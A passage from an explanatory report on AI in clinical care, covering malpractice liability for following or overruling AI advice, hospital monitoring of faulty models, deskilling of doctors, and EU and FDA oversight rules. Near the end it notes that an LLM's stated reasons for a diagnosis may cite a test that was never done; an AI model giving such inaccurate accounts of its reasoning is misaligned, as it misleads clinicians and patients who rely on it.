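These jurors read short summaries and did not hear rival experts or deliberate. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that most malpractice cases settle out of court, so the experiments measure a stage that few doctors reach. The results still matter because doctors respond to the risk they perceive, and lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely decision in mind.

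The penalty for overruling an AI may also depend on how standard its advice is. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. All read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

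When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave 5.45 to the physician who accepted it and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it scored 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers treat as equivalent. A doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so the first comparison mixes two faults. But the physicians rated 4.74 and 5.16 both gave the nonstandard dose, the first against the AI's advice and the second with it, so the AI's support itself seems to have raised the rating. German physicians, whose testimony often decides such cases in Germany, made the same distinction, but German laypeople did not clearly make it.

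If diagnosis works the same way, doctors can reject unusual AI advice without much legal risk. Wrong advice that looks like normal practice would be legally riskier to reject, and it is also harder to recognise as wrong.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Responsibility would fall on developers, and on hospitals or insurers that made doctors use the product. The AMA has a point, because a doctor often can't check whether the AI worked from complete laboratory results. Developers have also been able to avoid liability. In an Alabama case over a death, the maker of heart-screening software did so because its licence left final decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable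 when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework also targets contract clauses on who covers a vendor's legal costs.

As described, though, the shield would protect a doctor who follows a wrong AI but not one who overrules a correct AI, because in the second case the AI didn't cause the injury. In the example above, the shield would remove the 50% and leave the 73%, so a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would always follow the AI. But hospitals and developers that had to pay for an AI's errors would have more reason to look for them.

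### One faulty model, many patients

A faulty model can harm more patients than an overconfident doctor because it repeats its error wherever it is used. If a doctor sees 1,000 patients a year and a model advises on 100,000, an error that affects one patient in 200 will reach five people through the doctor and 500 through the model.

The same repetition makes the model's error easier to find in pooled data. Suppose a hospital's doctors record their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and disagree with it in 20% of cases. An update then makes the AI worse, and they disagree in 25%. A doctor with 20 such cases a week will see five disagreements on average instead of four, and she can't tell that from an ordinary week. A hospital with 1,000 cases a week will see about 250 instead of 200, and chance alone would seldom move the weekly count by more than about 25.

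An overall count can hide a fault that affects only some patients. The biased model in Jabbour's experiment diagnosed pneumonia too often in people aged 80 or over. If these patients make up 50 of a hospital's 1,000 cases, and the disagreement rate in their cases rises from 20% to 50%, the hospital's total number of disagreements rises only from 200 to 215. Within the group of 50, it rises from 10 to 25, which is much easier to notice. Hospitals therefore need to break the counts down by age, complaint and clinic, though a hospital that checks enough small groups will also get some false alarms.

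Disagreement between doctors and the AI is a useful signal only if doctors form their own view first. If they read the AI's answer and increasingly adopt it, disagreement will fall even as the AI gets worse. To catch errors that doctors and the AI share, a hospital still needs to audit outcomes for a random sample of patients. If an AI is right 85% of the time, an audit of 200 cases could estimate its accuracy to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a serious decline.

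Some evidence suggests that pooled data can reveal problems clinicians miss. Sánchez describes a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers independently checked it against outcomes, its AUROC was only 0.63, not much better than guessing. The problem had not been noticed in routine use. But this was a single check of a model already in use, and it doesn't show that continuous monitoring would have protected patients.

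After an experiment with heart sounds in which few participants noticed that the AI was failing, Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should monitor the AI, because they are better placed than a hurried physician to track shifts in the patients and in how the AI treats particular groups. They suggest judging human oversight by whether doctor and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Their participants failed the first test while the AI was performing well and the second once it got worse. The experiment did not test monitoring by hospitals or developers, and there seems to be no trial showing that patients did better when hospitals monitored an AI in this way.

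It is also not settled who would do the monitoring. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because faults in an opaque system are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants regulators to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring needs information from both sides, because a developer can compare a model's behaviour across many hospitals, while the hospital has the records that show what happened to the patients.

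### Losing the skill to check

Monitoring by disagreement relies on doctors staying good at diagnosing without AI. A study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, gives some reason to doubt that they will. Sánchez reports that doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomizing anyone, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

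AI also finds adenomas that doctors miss. In two randomized trials that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a department's detection rate rose by 9 to 14 percentage points with AI and fell by 6 points without it, the department would still find more adenomas than before AI, as long as it used AI in more than 40% of examinations. Skill loss is therefore a poor argument for giving up AI. It matters more for safety, because doctors who have lost skill are less able to notice what the AI has missed or to carry on when it breaks down.

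A hospital could test doctors' unaided skill by switching the AI off for a random selection of patients. It would need roughly 800 examinations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, which is feasible for a large department but not for a single doctor. Based on the trials' figures, every 100 examinations without AI would also leave 9 to 14 patients with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Testing doctors on stored cases with known outcomes would avoid that harm, although they may try harder when they know they are being tested.

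Where doctors already record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, hospitals can use those first diagnoses to measure unaided skill with no extra work from the doctors. Schlicker and colleagues think recording a diagnosis first might also help preserve that skill, which would be a better reason for this commit-first approach than its results so far.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect malfunctions, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls "automation bias".

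The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* puts medical devices in the later group. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where other laws already contain similar ones.

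Even when Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may achieve little. Most people who used the AI in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that it made errors but often followed it anyway. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. Even a developer that can point to a warning in its manual can hardly show that a doctor had it in mind at the end of a night shift.

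American law uses human oversight differently, as a condition for exempting software from regulation. A 2016 statute excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

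Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA's guidance warns of automation bias when time is short. Software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition because a clinician may have no chance to review anything. But the FDA did not say which decisions count as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

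The American condition concerns only whether a clinician could check the advice. She may not check it, and checking may not help. Han's readers often accepted wrong answers even when a card showed them where to look. An LLM makes the condition harder to apply because the reasons it gives for a diagnosis may include a test that was never done.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but the agency oversees only software that meets the definition of a device. The European rules also depend largely on a system's intended use. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient may well be using a system that neither set of rules covers.
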